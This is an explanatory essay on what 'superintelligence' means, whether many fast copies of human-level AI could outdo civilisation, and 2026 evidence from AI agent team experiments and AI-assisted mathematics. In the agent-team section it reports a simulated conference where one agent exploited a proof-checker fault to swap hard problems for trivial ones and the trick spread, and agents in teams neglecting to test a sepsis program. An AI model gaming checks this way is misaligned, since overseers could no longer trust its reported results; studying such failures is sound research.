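The last difference is that people may be unable to check a superintelligence's work or add to it. They usually can with an AGI at the level of one expert, because somebody else has the same skills. Aguirre calls superintelligence "by definition unpredictable by us", which suggests that people could no longer follow what it was doing. But checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. If a machine proposes an antibiotic that no chemist would have thought of, an ordinary laboratory can still test whether it kills bacteria.

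Plans are harder to check than discoveries of this kind. A company that adopts a machine's ten-year strategy may not learn whether it was good until the ten years are over, and even then it won't know how the alternatives would have turned out. People might therefore lose the ability to judge a machine's plans while they could still judge much of its science. This makes people's ability to check a machine's work a poor test for superintelligence in general, though it matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to trust a particular machine.

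### AlphaFold, the universal expert and the genius

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its chemical building blocks. Morris and colleagues class it as superhuman but narrow. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judges it more accurate at this task than the most capable scientists. AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had determined by experiment, and laboratories can check its predictions the same way. It is not an AGI, because it can't do anything else.

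A system that beats all of humanity together at one narrow task is not thereby a superintelligence. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) imagines all the world's chess grandmasters jointly choosing one move a day against AlphaZero, a later relative of AlphaGo that also plays chess. The paper predicts that AlphaZero would win 100 games before the grandmasters won one. Nobody has run this contest, but the prediction is reasonable if the grandmasters can't use chess programs. Even if AlphaZero won, it would still be unable to do everyday tasks such as booking a flight.

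A system at expert level in every field is the reverse case, with great breadth but no lead over the best specialists. Hendrycks and colleagues would call it AGI if it also had ordinary abilities such as memory. A project that needs a chemist, a statistician and a factory engineer normally requires three people and many meetings, whereas the system could notice while designing a molecule that it would be too expensive to manufacture. It might therefore do better than a small team on problems that cut across several fields. Checking all of its work would take several specialists, each checking the part in their own field.

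Such a system would still be far from outdoing civilisation, because the best specialists would beat it in their own fields and could all work at the same time.

A genius is far ahead of other people, but only in a small area. A machine with the mind of Albert Einstein, running at ordinary human speed, would be extraordinary at physics and unremarkable at accountancy, Finnish or surgery. It would be AGI or close to it by Hendrycks and colleagues' standard, since Einstein was a well-educated adult. It might not even be Competent on Morris and colleagues' scale, because people with the relevant skills would outperform it at most tasks. It would not be a superintelligence in either sense, since humanity in 1915 had Einstein's abilities as well as everyone else's.

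### Transformative AI and the country of geniuses

Some terms define AI by its effect on the world, regardless of how it compares with people. The best known is "transformative AI". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used it in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

AI could be transformative without being superintelligent. Millions of cheap systems with the skills of an average office worker could reshape the economy, even if any good specialist could outdo each of them. A superintelligence could also fail to be transformative, for example if its builders kept it switched off. Karnofsky's term "transformative AI" is useful for thinking about the economy and politics because it defines AI by its consequences, but nobody can be sure a machine qualifies until the change is under way.

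AGI can also be defined by how much money it earns. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, the online version of a chapter of Aguirre's essay, mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that would earn OpenAI $100 billion. Whether a system meets such a definition depends on prices, competitors and laws as well as on the system itself. Morris and colleagues argue for defining AGI by what a system can do, because legal or social obstacles may keep a capable system out of use.

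In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, described "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, runs as millions of copies and works perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as people. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" consists of a very large number of AIs, each at least as clever as a brilliant person. He does not define the country by whether it can outperform the rest of the world. Its members might duplicate one another's work, as human scientists do, and they would have to wait for experiments in laboratories outside the datacenter.

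Aguirre's "bare baseline" for superintelligence is very similar to Amodei's country, which he cites in a footnote. It consists of many AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed and coordinating extremely well. He compares dealing with them to negotiating with a more advanced civilisation. Coordination makes this comparison plausible, because without it the same machines would be many gifted individuals getting in one another's way.

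### What companies and campaigners mean by the word

Technology companies use "superintelligence" to mean several things. In *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023), three of OpenAI's leaders wrote that, within ten years, AI systems might exceed experts' skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. This compares the machine's skill with that of individuals and its output with that of a company, which is still far smaller than humanity. A year later, OpenAI had a five-level scale of progress that included AI able to do "the work of an organization". Fortune (2024) asked where superintelligence belonged on that scale.

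*AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors, defines superintelligence in the individual sense, as AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In the scenario, very large numbers of AI copies do much of the work of changing the world, but they are not part of the definition.

Meta named its new AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then published a short manifesto in which he promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" to help them pursue their own goals. He gave no standard for telling a superintelligent assistant from a very good one. A superintelligence that rivals the whole of civilisation could hardly be a personal possession like a phone, since each owner would have something more capable than all of humanity.

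Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has since used "superintelligence" to mean something much more powerful. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes his warning that people could hardly keep control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". "1000x" could mean that the machine has a thousand times one person's output, which would let it do the work of a medium-sized company. It could also mean that the machine thinks a thousand times better, if that means anything, in which case it might solve problems that no number of people could.

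Campaigners mostly use "superintelligence" to name what they want governments to stop. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. It describes superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Here too, "all humans" could mean each person or everyone together.

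*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, gives a clearer definition, which is the closest of these to the civilisation sense. It warns that companies are trying to build AI that they believe will surpass the collective abilities of all humans, and it proposes preventing this for 20 years.

A ban must come before anyone shows that a machine has outdone humanity, because after that it would be too late. Proposals therefore regulate things that governments can measure earlier. Aguirre, for instance, wants to limit the computing power that developers may use to train and run AI systems. The civilisation definition explains what the limits are meant to prevent, but officials would not have to apply it to any particular machine, which makes it more practical for campaigners than it first appears.

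### When all AI becomes "Super Intelligence"

The United States government sets the lowest bar for using the term. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal agencies must as far as possible write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term.

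The order borrows its definition from a federal law on AI. It covers machine-based systems that, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This includes AlphaFold, spam filters and the software that recommends films. The definition omits any comparison with people, so a spam filter can be "Super Intelligence" even if it is worse than a child at everything else.

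The White House argued that the old name undersold the technology and that the new one better captures the "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of these systems, as Giella quotes. The order gives the new name to all AI systems, but this argument supports renaming only the best ones, which do much more than people expected when the term "artificial intelligence" first came into use. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, noted that Trump was rebranding AI with a term that already had a specialist meaning.

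The order's use of the word can confuse readers about what people are proposing. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), published six days before the order, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban one type of AI. A reader who took the word's meaning from the order would think they wanted to ban spam filters too. An official could also promise to promote "Super Intelligence" in schools and mean only that children should learn to use a chatbot.

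Agencies have not adopted the new vocabulary consistently. Giella found that the Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science while half of the twelve listed projects at its Office of Science still had "AI" in their names. The inconsistency is mostly an inconvenience. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, expects that organisations will have to track both terms, which won't always cover the same systems.

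Loose use of the word "superintelligence" especially confuses arguments about risk. Bostrom's warnings concern a machine that could out-plan and out-invent its opponents. If people call today's software superintelligence, they may conclude that superintelligence has arrived without disaster and that the warnings were wrong. Others may wrongly credit a chatbot with the power to defeat a civilisation. A smaller shift in meaning, from outperforming a whole civilisation to outperforming any individual, causes similar but less obvious confusion, because people may assume that a machine that can beat each expert alone can also beat all of them together.

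A lower bar also changes who can claim success. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever defines AGI decides when people can say it has arrived, and that this affects company valuations, regulation and public spending on research. Similarly, a company that promises investors superintelligence can keep that promise much more easily if the word means a very good assistant.

The order has not changed the law so far, which limits the damage. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" and possible changes to the existing legal definition of AI. Only Congress could write such changes into law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that Congress would do the same, except when referring to a frontier language model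 at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu's exception preserves a separate use for the term, but it doesn't specify whether a model qualifies by outperforming the best expert or everyone together.

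## Would many copies of a human-level AI outdo civilisation?

An AI system might outdo all of humanity without being cleverer than the best expert, if enough copies of it could work at the same time. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Whoever has one human-level AI can run vast numbers of copies of it.
2. The copies can think faster than people.
3. They can work together at least as well as people do.
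4. Thinking is what mainly limits science and planning.

If all four are true, enough copies would do more science and make better plans than everyone alive, even if no single copy were a genius. Together they would be what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence.

The argument is more convincing if "human-level" means that each copy can do a competent specialist's work. Genewein and colleagues use AGI for a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and the median adult cannot design a drug trial. Twelve million copies of such a system would equal the world's twelve million researchers only in number. Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers could produce specialists by training one copy on many lifetimes of simulated experience in a single speciality, then duplicating it as often as they needed.

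### Running the copies

Copying a trained AI system takes about as long as copying a large file, whereas a surgeon takes decades to raise and educate and can't be copied. Ngo, who later proposed the (t,n)-AGI measure, argued in *AGIs as collectives* (2020) that anyone who trained a single AGI would have strong reasons to copy it many times and let the copies share what they learned. He called the resulting group a collective AGI.

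Ngo compared this with how humans came to dominate chimpanzees. No single human was clever enough to take over the world, but millions of people built a shared culture that made them far more capable together. Copies of an AI system could accumulate knowledge in the same way. They could also redesign how they worked together, so that information reached the copies that needed it.

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, all of which grow as computers improve.

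| Advantage | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds |
| Internal processing speed | Thinking faster, or following many lines of thought at once |
| Working memory | Keeping far more information in mind than a person can |
| Independence from hardware | Moving to a better computer, perhaps while running |
| Lossless replication | Duplicating a system together with everything it has learned |
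| Sharing of experience | Passing one copy's learning directly to the others |

How many copies could run depends on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new algorithm does the same job with half the operations, effective compute doubles although the machines stay the same. Genewein and colleagues estimate its yearly growth by multiplying three trends:

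1.5 (computing power per dollar) × 2.5 (spending on hardware) × 3 (efficiency of algorithms) = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold growth per year. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, so for every copy that can run today, ten billion could run then, which is more than the number of people alive.

The first factor is the most reliable, because computing power per dollar has grown at about this rate for sixty years. The third is based on roughly a decade of data, and some estimates put it at six instead of three, which would double the total.

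The second factor is the least likely to last. Growth of 2.5 times a year compounds to about 9,500 times in a decade. At that rate, a budget of $20 billion, much less than AI companies already spend each year, would reach $190 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year. Unless the world economy also grew enormously, spending would have to level off.

If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still cut the cost of a fixed amount of AI work by at least three quarters each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years. Developers could then run about a million times as many copies for the same money, instead of ten billion times as many. They might also use the savings to run larger models, and so have fewer but better copies.

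MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a similar projection for research. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers needed to contribute as much. They estimate that the cost of running a system of given ability falls tenfold a year and that the computing power available to run such systems grows 2.5-fold, so AI research effort grows 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. A 25-fold increase is a rise of 2,400 per cent, or 600 times the human rate, which is the basis for their claim that AI research effort is growing more than 500 times as fast.

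These growth rates alone don't determine when AI effort will overtake human effort, because that also depends on how much AI effort there is at the start. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with the equivalent of 100,000 expert researchers. The table shows how long the copies would then take to match humanity in number.

| Yearly growth in the number of copies | Years to match 12 million researchers | Years to match 8.2 billion people |
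|---|---|---|
| 25 times | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| 4 times | 3.5 | 8.2 |

Starting with only 1,000 copies would add 1.4 years at the fastest rate and 3.3 years at the slowest. The first premise therefore holds even with large errors in the estimates, as long as somebody builds a suitable AI and growth continues for several years afterwards. It would fail if each copy needed so much computing power that only a handful could run at first, and if costs then stopped falling.

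The second premise is also plausible, but running each copy faster leaves fewer chips for running more copies. At best, computers that can run ten million copies at human speed can run ten thousand copies at a thousand times human speed. Even that may not be possible, because some computing steps have to wait for others. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that processors had hardly become faster at such step-by-step work since 2004. Chipmakers had mostly added more processors that work side by side, which are better suited to running more copies than to making one copy think faster.

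Computers are already extremely fast by biological standards. Yudkowsky calculated that if people had talked without pause for 150,000 years, their longest conversation would contain about a trillion statements. A 2013 processor could carry out a hundred times as many operations in a day, one after another. Each operation does far less than a statement, so we can't infer from this how fast an AI would think, but the comparison makes Amodei's guess of 10 to 100 times human speed seem modest.

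### One mind, many copies or many services

The third premise is about how well the copies would work together. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo compares a group of AGIs with a single system that can do the same amount of intellectual work. The parts of a single system fit together closely because they learn together. He thinks this is why a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people collaborating. If so, doubling the number of copies would add less than doubling the size of the mind.

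A group is easier to reorganise than an individual mind, since people can restructure a company in a week but can't rewire their brains. AI copies might also avoid the bottleneck of language by exchanging data in other forms and at much higher rates. A commenter on Ngo's post doubted that there is always a clear difference between one AI and several. Copies that continually shared their memories and internal states would be hard to distinguish from one large system.

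Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a different arrangement in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a particular kind of task, instead of a general mind with its own goals. He argued that automating AI research and development is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and that this path does not depend on AGI agents.

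If Drexler is right, machines could surpass civilisation without anyone building or copying a human-level AI. One AI service might propose molecules for a new antibiotic, another might predict which are toxic, and a third might plan the trials. Connecting the services would be difficult, because each might miss problems that involve several of them. Ngo's copies would each be generally intelligent, so any of them might notice such a problem, and they could swap roles when the work changed.

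The copies' similarity would also be a weakness. Genewein and colleagues say that human groups outperform individuals mainly because their members work in parallel and have different specialities. They consider it an open question whether groups of near-identical language models would gain much from specialisation.

In the earlier calculation, the best of a million independent human plans scored about 149, against an average of 100. If a million copies produced plans with the same average but half the variation, their best plan would score about 124, slightly worse than the best from a hundred people. Developers could increase the variation by giving copies different training or instructions, but they would have to do so deliberately.

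### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Several experiments in 2026 tested how well AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools, work in groups. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In each team, one agent acted as project manager, dividing the task into eight parts and giving each to a different agent to program. In the basic version, the programmers could not message one another.

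One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had two goals: to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so reaching the first goal meant treating at least 27 people, which raised the average cost across all 100 to about $1,445. The agents could not meet both goals, and the experiment measured which one they gave up.

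Using a more capable model didn't reliably make a better team. In the sepsis task, the teams' programs missed more patients than the single agents' programs did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases, which means about 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17 points.

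Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a shared duty to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was failing to detect sick patients and try to fix it. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the five models, but the difference fell to 4 points after adjustment for those three behaviours. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

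Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before work began. This brought the sepsis teams back to roughly the level of single agents.

These results are weaker evidence against the third premise than they first appear. They concern which goal a team favours, so they don't show that teams write worse software. The teams that missed more patients also saved more money. But an organisation that neglects one of its goals when it divides the work plans poorly, even if every part of the work is good.

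Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, measured performance more directly. They gave agents 77 scenarios in which several people's requests competed for a shared resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In one arrangement, a single coordinating agent served everyone, while in another, each person had their own agent and the agents could message one another.

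The separate agents did worse overall in all four types of scenario. When they had to share a computing budget among researchers, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent for a single coordinator. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 per cent. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent to 10 per cent.

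Messages often arrived too late. In scenarios where agents placed a group order or made a booking, the agent that completed it had almost always been sent the relevant request, but it had received the message by the time it acted in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Blocking the agent from checking out until it had read its messages let Opus 5 teams succeed in 73 per cent of the cases they had previously failed, compared with about 46 per cent when those cases were simply run again.

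Some changes made teams better than the coordinator. In about 70 per cent of cases at a fully booked clinic, Opus 5 teams both gave urgent patients an appointment in time and rebooked the patients they displaced. The coordinator did so in 84 per cent. Three more instructions, including one to finish the booking before ending the call, raised the teams' rate to 95 per cent. Teams of four or eight also shared the computing budget better than the coordinator when they had a leader told to rank jobs by value, but teams of sixteen did not.

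Copies that worked for one developer would have an advantage over these agents, which each served a different person. The copies could start with a shared goal, and somebody could design the organisation around it. Paliskara and colleagues also cite cases in which teams do well, including OpenAI's use of a large number of agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. But in other research they cite, a single agent often matched a team of similar agents, and coordination made agents less accurate on tasks whose steps must be done in order.

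Two other experiments show that groups can perform worse when their agents are too similar. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services that could complete eight requests in total. They left more capacity unused when all nine received the same random number than when each received a different one. In two of the models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both cases, but agents given the same number tended to crowd into the same service at once.

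*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) compared AI agents with people. After they all received the same traffic warning, the agents kept avoiding the emptier road. Of the 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, while no agent did. People responded to the same information in more varied ways, which may have spread them more evenly between the roads.

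Fast communication can spread bad habits too. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference at which AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent discovered that a fault in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Other agents protested, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

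The third premise is only that copies would work together as well as people do. Only the experiment about roads tested this. The others compared AI teams with a single AI or with differently organised AI teams. Human organisations also suffer from unread messages, idle members and duties that everyone leaves to someone else. Psychologists first studied the last of these problems, diffusion of responsibility, in people who failed to help in emergencies.

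The largest team in *Worse Together* had 52 agents, so its results do not show how a million would behave. Most of the successful remedies were simple, which suggests that better organisation could bring large gains. However, people designed those remedies after watching particular failures, and the remedies differed between settings. A group the size of a civilisation would probably fail in ways that do not appear in a group of nine. People could not watch every copy, so the copies would have to find and correct those failures themselves.

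### Waiting for experiments

The fourth premise, that thinking is the main limit on science and planning, has attracted the most criticism. Kevin Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism", and he expected slow processes to hold back even very fast minds. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he discusses a scenario in which a new AI works out how to design proteins within hours, orders some from laboratories by email and uses them to build tiny machines two days later.

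Kelly replies that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it. Researchers need new data from experiments on living things, which take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Computer simulations would help, but researchers would have to check them against real cells, which would still age at their normal rate.

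This is a strong objection to a transformation that takes days, but a weaker one to the claim that AI could surpass civilisation over years, because Kelly accepts that AI would speed up science. Civilisation also has to wait for the same experiments on cells and in colliders, so the copies can still outdo it by choosing better experiments. To do that, they need access to laboratories, which civilisation already has.

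Yudkowsky agrees that waiting matters, and describes time as a resource of its own that lets events happen one after another. Inventors could not have developed the jet aeroplane at the same time as the first internal combustion engine, because the jet depended on the engine. Extra people don't remove such dependencies, which may be why Intel never doubled its research staff to produce new chips twice as fast. Faster thinkers can go through a sequence of ideas more quickly, but only if thinking is what takes the time.

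Mathematics is the clearest case in which faster thinking would speed up progress. A mathematician needs hardly any equipment, so thinking a thousand times faster might bring almost a thousandfold increase in progress. Particle physics is at the opposite extreme, because its researchers already compete for time on a few enormous machines. Yudkowsky sees no obvious way in which faster-thinking physicists would speed it up. He adds that astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescopes.

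He argues that most research is closer to mathematics in this respect. Many laboratories close at night so that their staff can sleep, which would make little sense if equipment were the main limit. By contrast, astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute of machine time. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because some experiments, such as growing bacteria in an incubator, continue after the staff have gone home and may still limit the pace of research.

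Yudkowsky also suggests picturing a fast AI as a "high-speed human civilization trapped in a box with slow Internet access", rather than as a helpless spirit trapped in a statue. If the civilisation in the box thinks a thousand times as fast as people outside, a bacterial culture that takes an outside laboratory 12 hours to grow takes about 500 days for the inhabitants, and a three-month patient trial takes 250 years.

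They could spend those 250 years reanalysing every published experiment, preparing for each possible result and designing faster instruments. If slow equipment were holding everything back, they would put most of their effort into improving it. Yudkowsky concedes that new equipment takes much longer to build than new software, so waiting for it could still prevent a very sudden explosion.

Yudkowsky expected that if an AI could predict the structure of proteins by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology (machines built from individual molecules) would follow very soon. AlphaFold has since accurately predicted the structures of a great many proteins, but molecular nanotechnology has not followed. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who was imagining a superintelligence that would use the predictions. But it does suggest that solving the thinking part of a problem can leave much of the work undone.

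MacAskill and Moorhouse use an economic model of research to estimate how much thinking it would take to overcome these obstacles. They calculate that a 600-fold increase in total research effort over ten years would produce as much technological progress as a century at the present rate. The model allows for discoveries becoming harder to find and for researchers duplicating one another's work. To be cautious about slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. In their conservative projection, AI research effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort, a thousand times the increase they think necessary.

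They give three reasons for thinking that experiments would not cancel most of this gain:

- Overall progress depends on the average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and theory could race ahead even if drug development did not.
- With so much thinking available, researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years choosing and analysing the most useful experiments.
- AI systems could become experts in many fields at once and notice connections that human specialists miss.

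The second reason is the most important, because it explains how more thinking could partly replace experiments. The first supports the copying argument less, because an ASI, as Genewein and colleagues define it, has to outperform experts in virtually every field, and a century's progress in mathematics would not cure diseases.

The increase from 600-fold to 10,000-fold is also a guess, based on the assumption that enough extra thought can make up for missing equipment. If a discovery needs a fixed number of hours on a particular instrument, extra thinkers can't produce more of these discoveries until someone builds more instruments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect investment and robots to provide them, but that takes time and requires the copies to control factories or persuade people to help.

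### Outcomes that nobody can predict

Planning is also limited because some facts about the future cannot be discovered by thought alone. In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed treating AI as a "normal technology". Genewein and colleagues take this to mean that AGI might have profound effects, but no greater than those of the internet or smartphones, and that these effects would arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt.

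Limits on prediction are one reason to expect less from vast numbers of copies. Weather, economies and elections depend on many small events that nobody can measure precisely. Suppose the best possible forecaster, using the information available, could predict the winner of a close election 70 per cent of the time, and the best human teams already manage 66 per cent. A million copies could then beat those teams by at most 4 percentage points.

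But good planning takes more than prediction. Someone who can't foresee an election result can prepare for both outcomes, watch for early signs and react first. Copies that think a hundred times as fast as people could revise a plan many times before a human rival responded. They could also choose goals that depend less on chance. Unpredictability limits how reliably anyone can achieve a particular outcome, but it may give an advantage to whoever adapts fastest.

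### Seven sources of friction

Genewein and colleagues discuss four routes from AGI to ASI: more computing power, new kinds of algorithm, groups of AI systems, and AI that improves AI. Copying combines more computing power with groups of AI systems. Genewein and colleagues also list seven obstacles that might slow progress or stop it for years.

| Obstacle | How it could hold AI back | What might counteract it |
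|---|---|---|
| Training data runs short | Developers struggle to train better systems | Data from simulations and from AI systems' own work |
| Money, energy or materials run short | Fewer copies can run | Higher earnings from AI, and greater efficiency |
| Neural networks prove insufficient | Developers can't build AGI with present methods | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Research gets harder | Each advance takes more effort | More AI researchers, and better ones |
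| Systems can't form new concepts | AI only recombines human ideas | Learning directly from the physical world |
| Evaluation fails | Developers can't tell whether superhuman work is improving | Tests that AI helps to create and run |
| People slow AI down deliberately | Laws or public opposition limit development | Economic and military competition |

A shortage of training data might stop developers from building a cleverer system, but it would not stop them from running more copies of the one they had. A shortage of electricity would directly limit the number of copies.

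Vast numbers of AI copies help most when research gets harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their traditional rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Finding and training those people took half a century. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, developers could run 18 times as many AI researchers within about 15 months. The extra researchers would still need equipment for their experiments.

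More copies would help least if AI systems could not form new concepts. Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's co-authors, suggested that training on human writing might confine them to concepts people already have. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern AI model trained on an enormous amount of text containing only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could work out general relativity, since it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus.

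They suggest that a large group of AI systems might still achieve superintelligence even if this barrier held back each member. That is plausible for problems that existing concepts can solve, however many steps they take, but less so for problems that need a new concept, which a million copies with the same blind spot might all miss. The barrier remains a hypothesis. People took thousands of years and many experiments to reach Newton's concepts, so one model's failure to do so alone would not prove that a well-equipped society of such models could not.

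### Whether numbers and speed are enough

Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of very fast human-level systems would amount to a superintelligence. Elsewhere in their report, they more cautiously ask which kinds of task such a group could handle. The answer probably differs greatly between fields.

Many fast copies of a human-level AI might well outdo all human experts in mathematics and software without being cleverer than the best of them, if the copies could organise themselves reasonably well. A large proof or program often divides into parts that different copies could work on. The copies could also check much of their work on a computer, where a reliable checker can reject bad ideas with little effort.

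Adding researchers doesn't speed up experimental science when the laboratories are already full, but choosing better experiments can. Suppose the world's laboratories can test 10,000 compounds a year, and one compound in 100,000 makes a useful antibiotic. If researchers choose compounds at random, they find one such drug every ten years on average. A thousand times as many researchers choosing at random would find no more, because the laboratories couldn't test any more compounds. If researchers could narrow the search so that one compound in 1,000 worked, they would find ten a year with the same laboratories.

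The copies might achieve this improvement through effort alone, by analysing each compound for the equivalent of several years before anyone tested it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect extra thinking to produce better choices, but how far this could go is uncertain. Genewein and colleagues report that today's models give better answers when they have more computing power to think about a problem, but that their performance eventually levels off. If the same happens to the copies, surpassing civilisation at experimental science would take either many more laboratories or a better kind of mind.

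The copies could try to build that mind themselves. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways AI could contribute to its own improvement. AI systems could design better algorithms and chips, produce knowledge and data for later systems to learn from, or divide their work more efficiently and invest what they save in further growth. AI research is also a promising field for large numbers of copies, because much of it is done on computers.

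The copying argument is stronger if the copies can build a successor that thinks better than they do, because they would not then have to outdo every laboratory and government themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that AI systems doing software research would make progress accelerate in this way without any increase in computing power. If each improvement made the next one much harder to find, the acceleration would soon die out. Even the fastest digital researchers would have to wait for large training runs to finish and for people or robots to build the next generation of chips.

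## How the AI systems of 2026 compare with groups of experts

Nobody has run a ten-year contest between an AI system and tens of thousands of organised experts. The existing evidence comes from problems that whole fields had failed to solve, tests against individual researchers, one contest with a team of ten, and ordinary office work. The results are very uneven. In 2026 AI systems settled some of the best-known open questions in mathematics, but in the same months they could not plan a pilot experiment or design a graphic as well as one competent employee.

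### Problems that had resisted whole fields

The zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how the prime numbers are spread out. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line in the plane of complex numbers.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers and announced the next day that every step was valid. Few people had expected a proof so soon. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated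 that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

It is hard to tell how much of the proof was people's work. Alpöge, an expert, worked on the problem alongside the model, and McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The division of work is clearer in an earlier attempt. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an employee who was not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis. Its first 650 ideas all failed. The employee told it to try again, and from then on mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going".

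Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Two of them developed the key mathematical ideas and 13 fed ideas to those two. Another 30 looked for new ideas without success, 13 checked the arguments, and the last two helped write the paper. The copies did not prove the hypothesis, but proved that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeros lie on the line. Mathematicians had worked for decades to raise that figure to 41.6 per cent.

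On that one number, a day and a half of AI work added more than decades of work by the specialists. But the proof combines a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri with a recent series by four other mathematicians, and Anthropic says that it draws heavily on both. Like any human mathematician, the model started from everything the field had published. The comparison is therefore only between the field's last step and the next one, which the model took, and the field had taken all the earlier steps without the model.

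### How large a group did the AI beat?

The Riemann hypothesis stayed open for 167 years, but the total effort spent on it was probably modest. If 200 mathematicians had worked on it full-time in every year since 1859, which is surely an overestimate for the nineteenth century, they would have put in 33,400 expert-years. The 2026 definition by Genewein and colleagues requires a machine to beat roughly 300,000 expert-years of work by people who coordinate well. Mathematicians working on the hypothesis mostly chose their own approaches, and many others avoided it because an ambitious failure is bad for a career.

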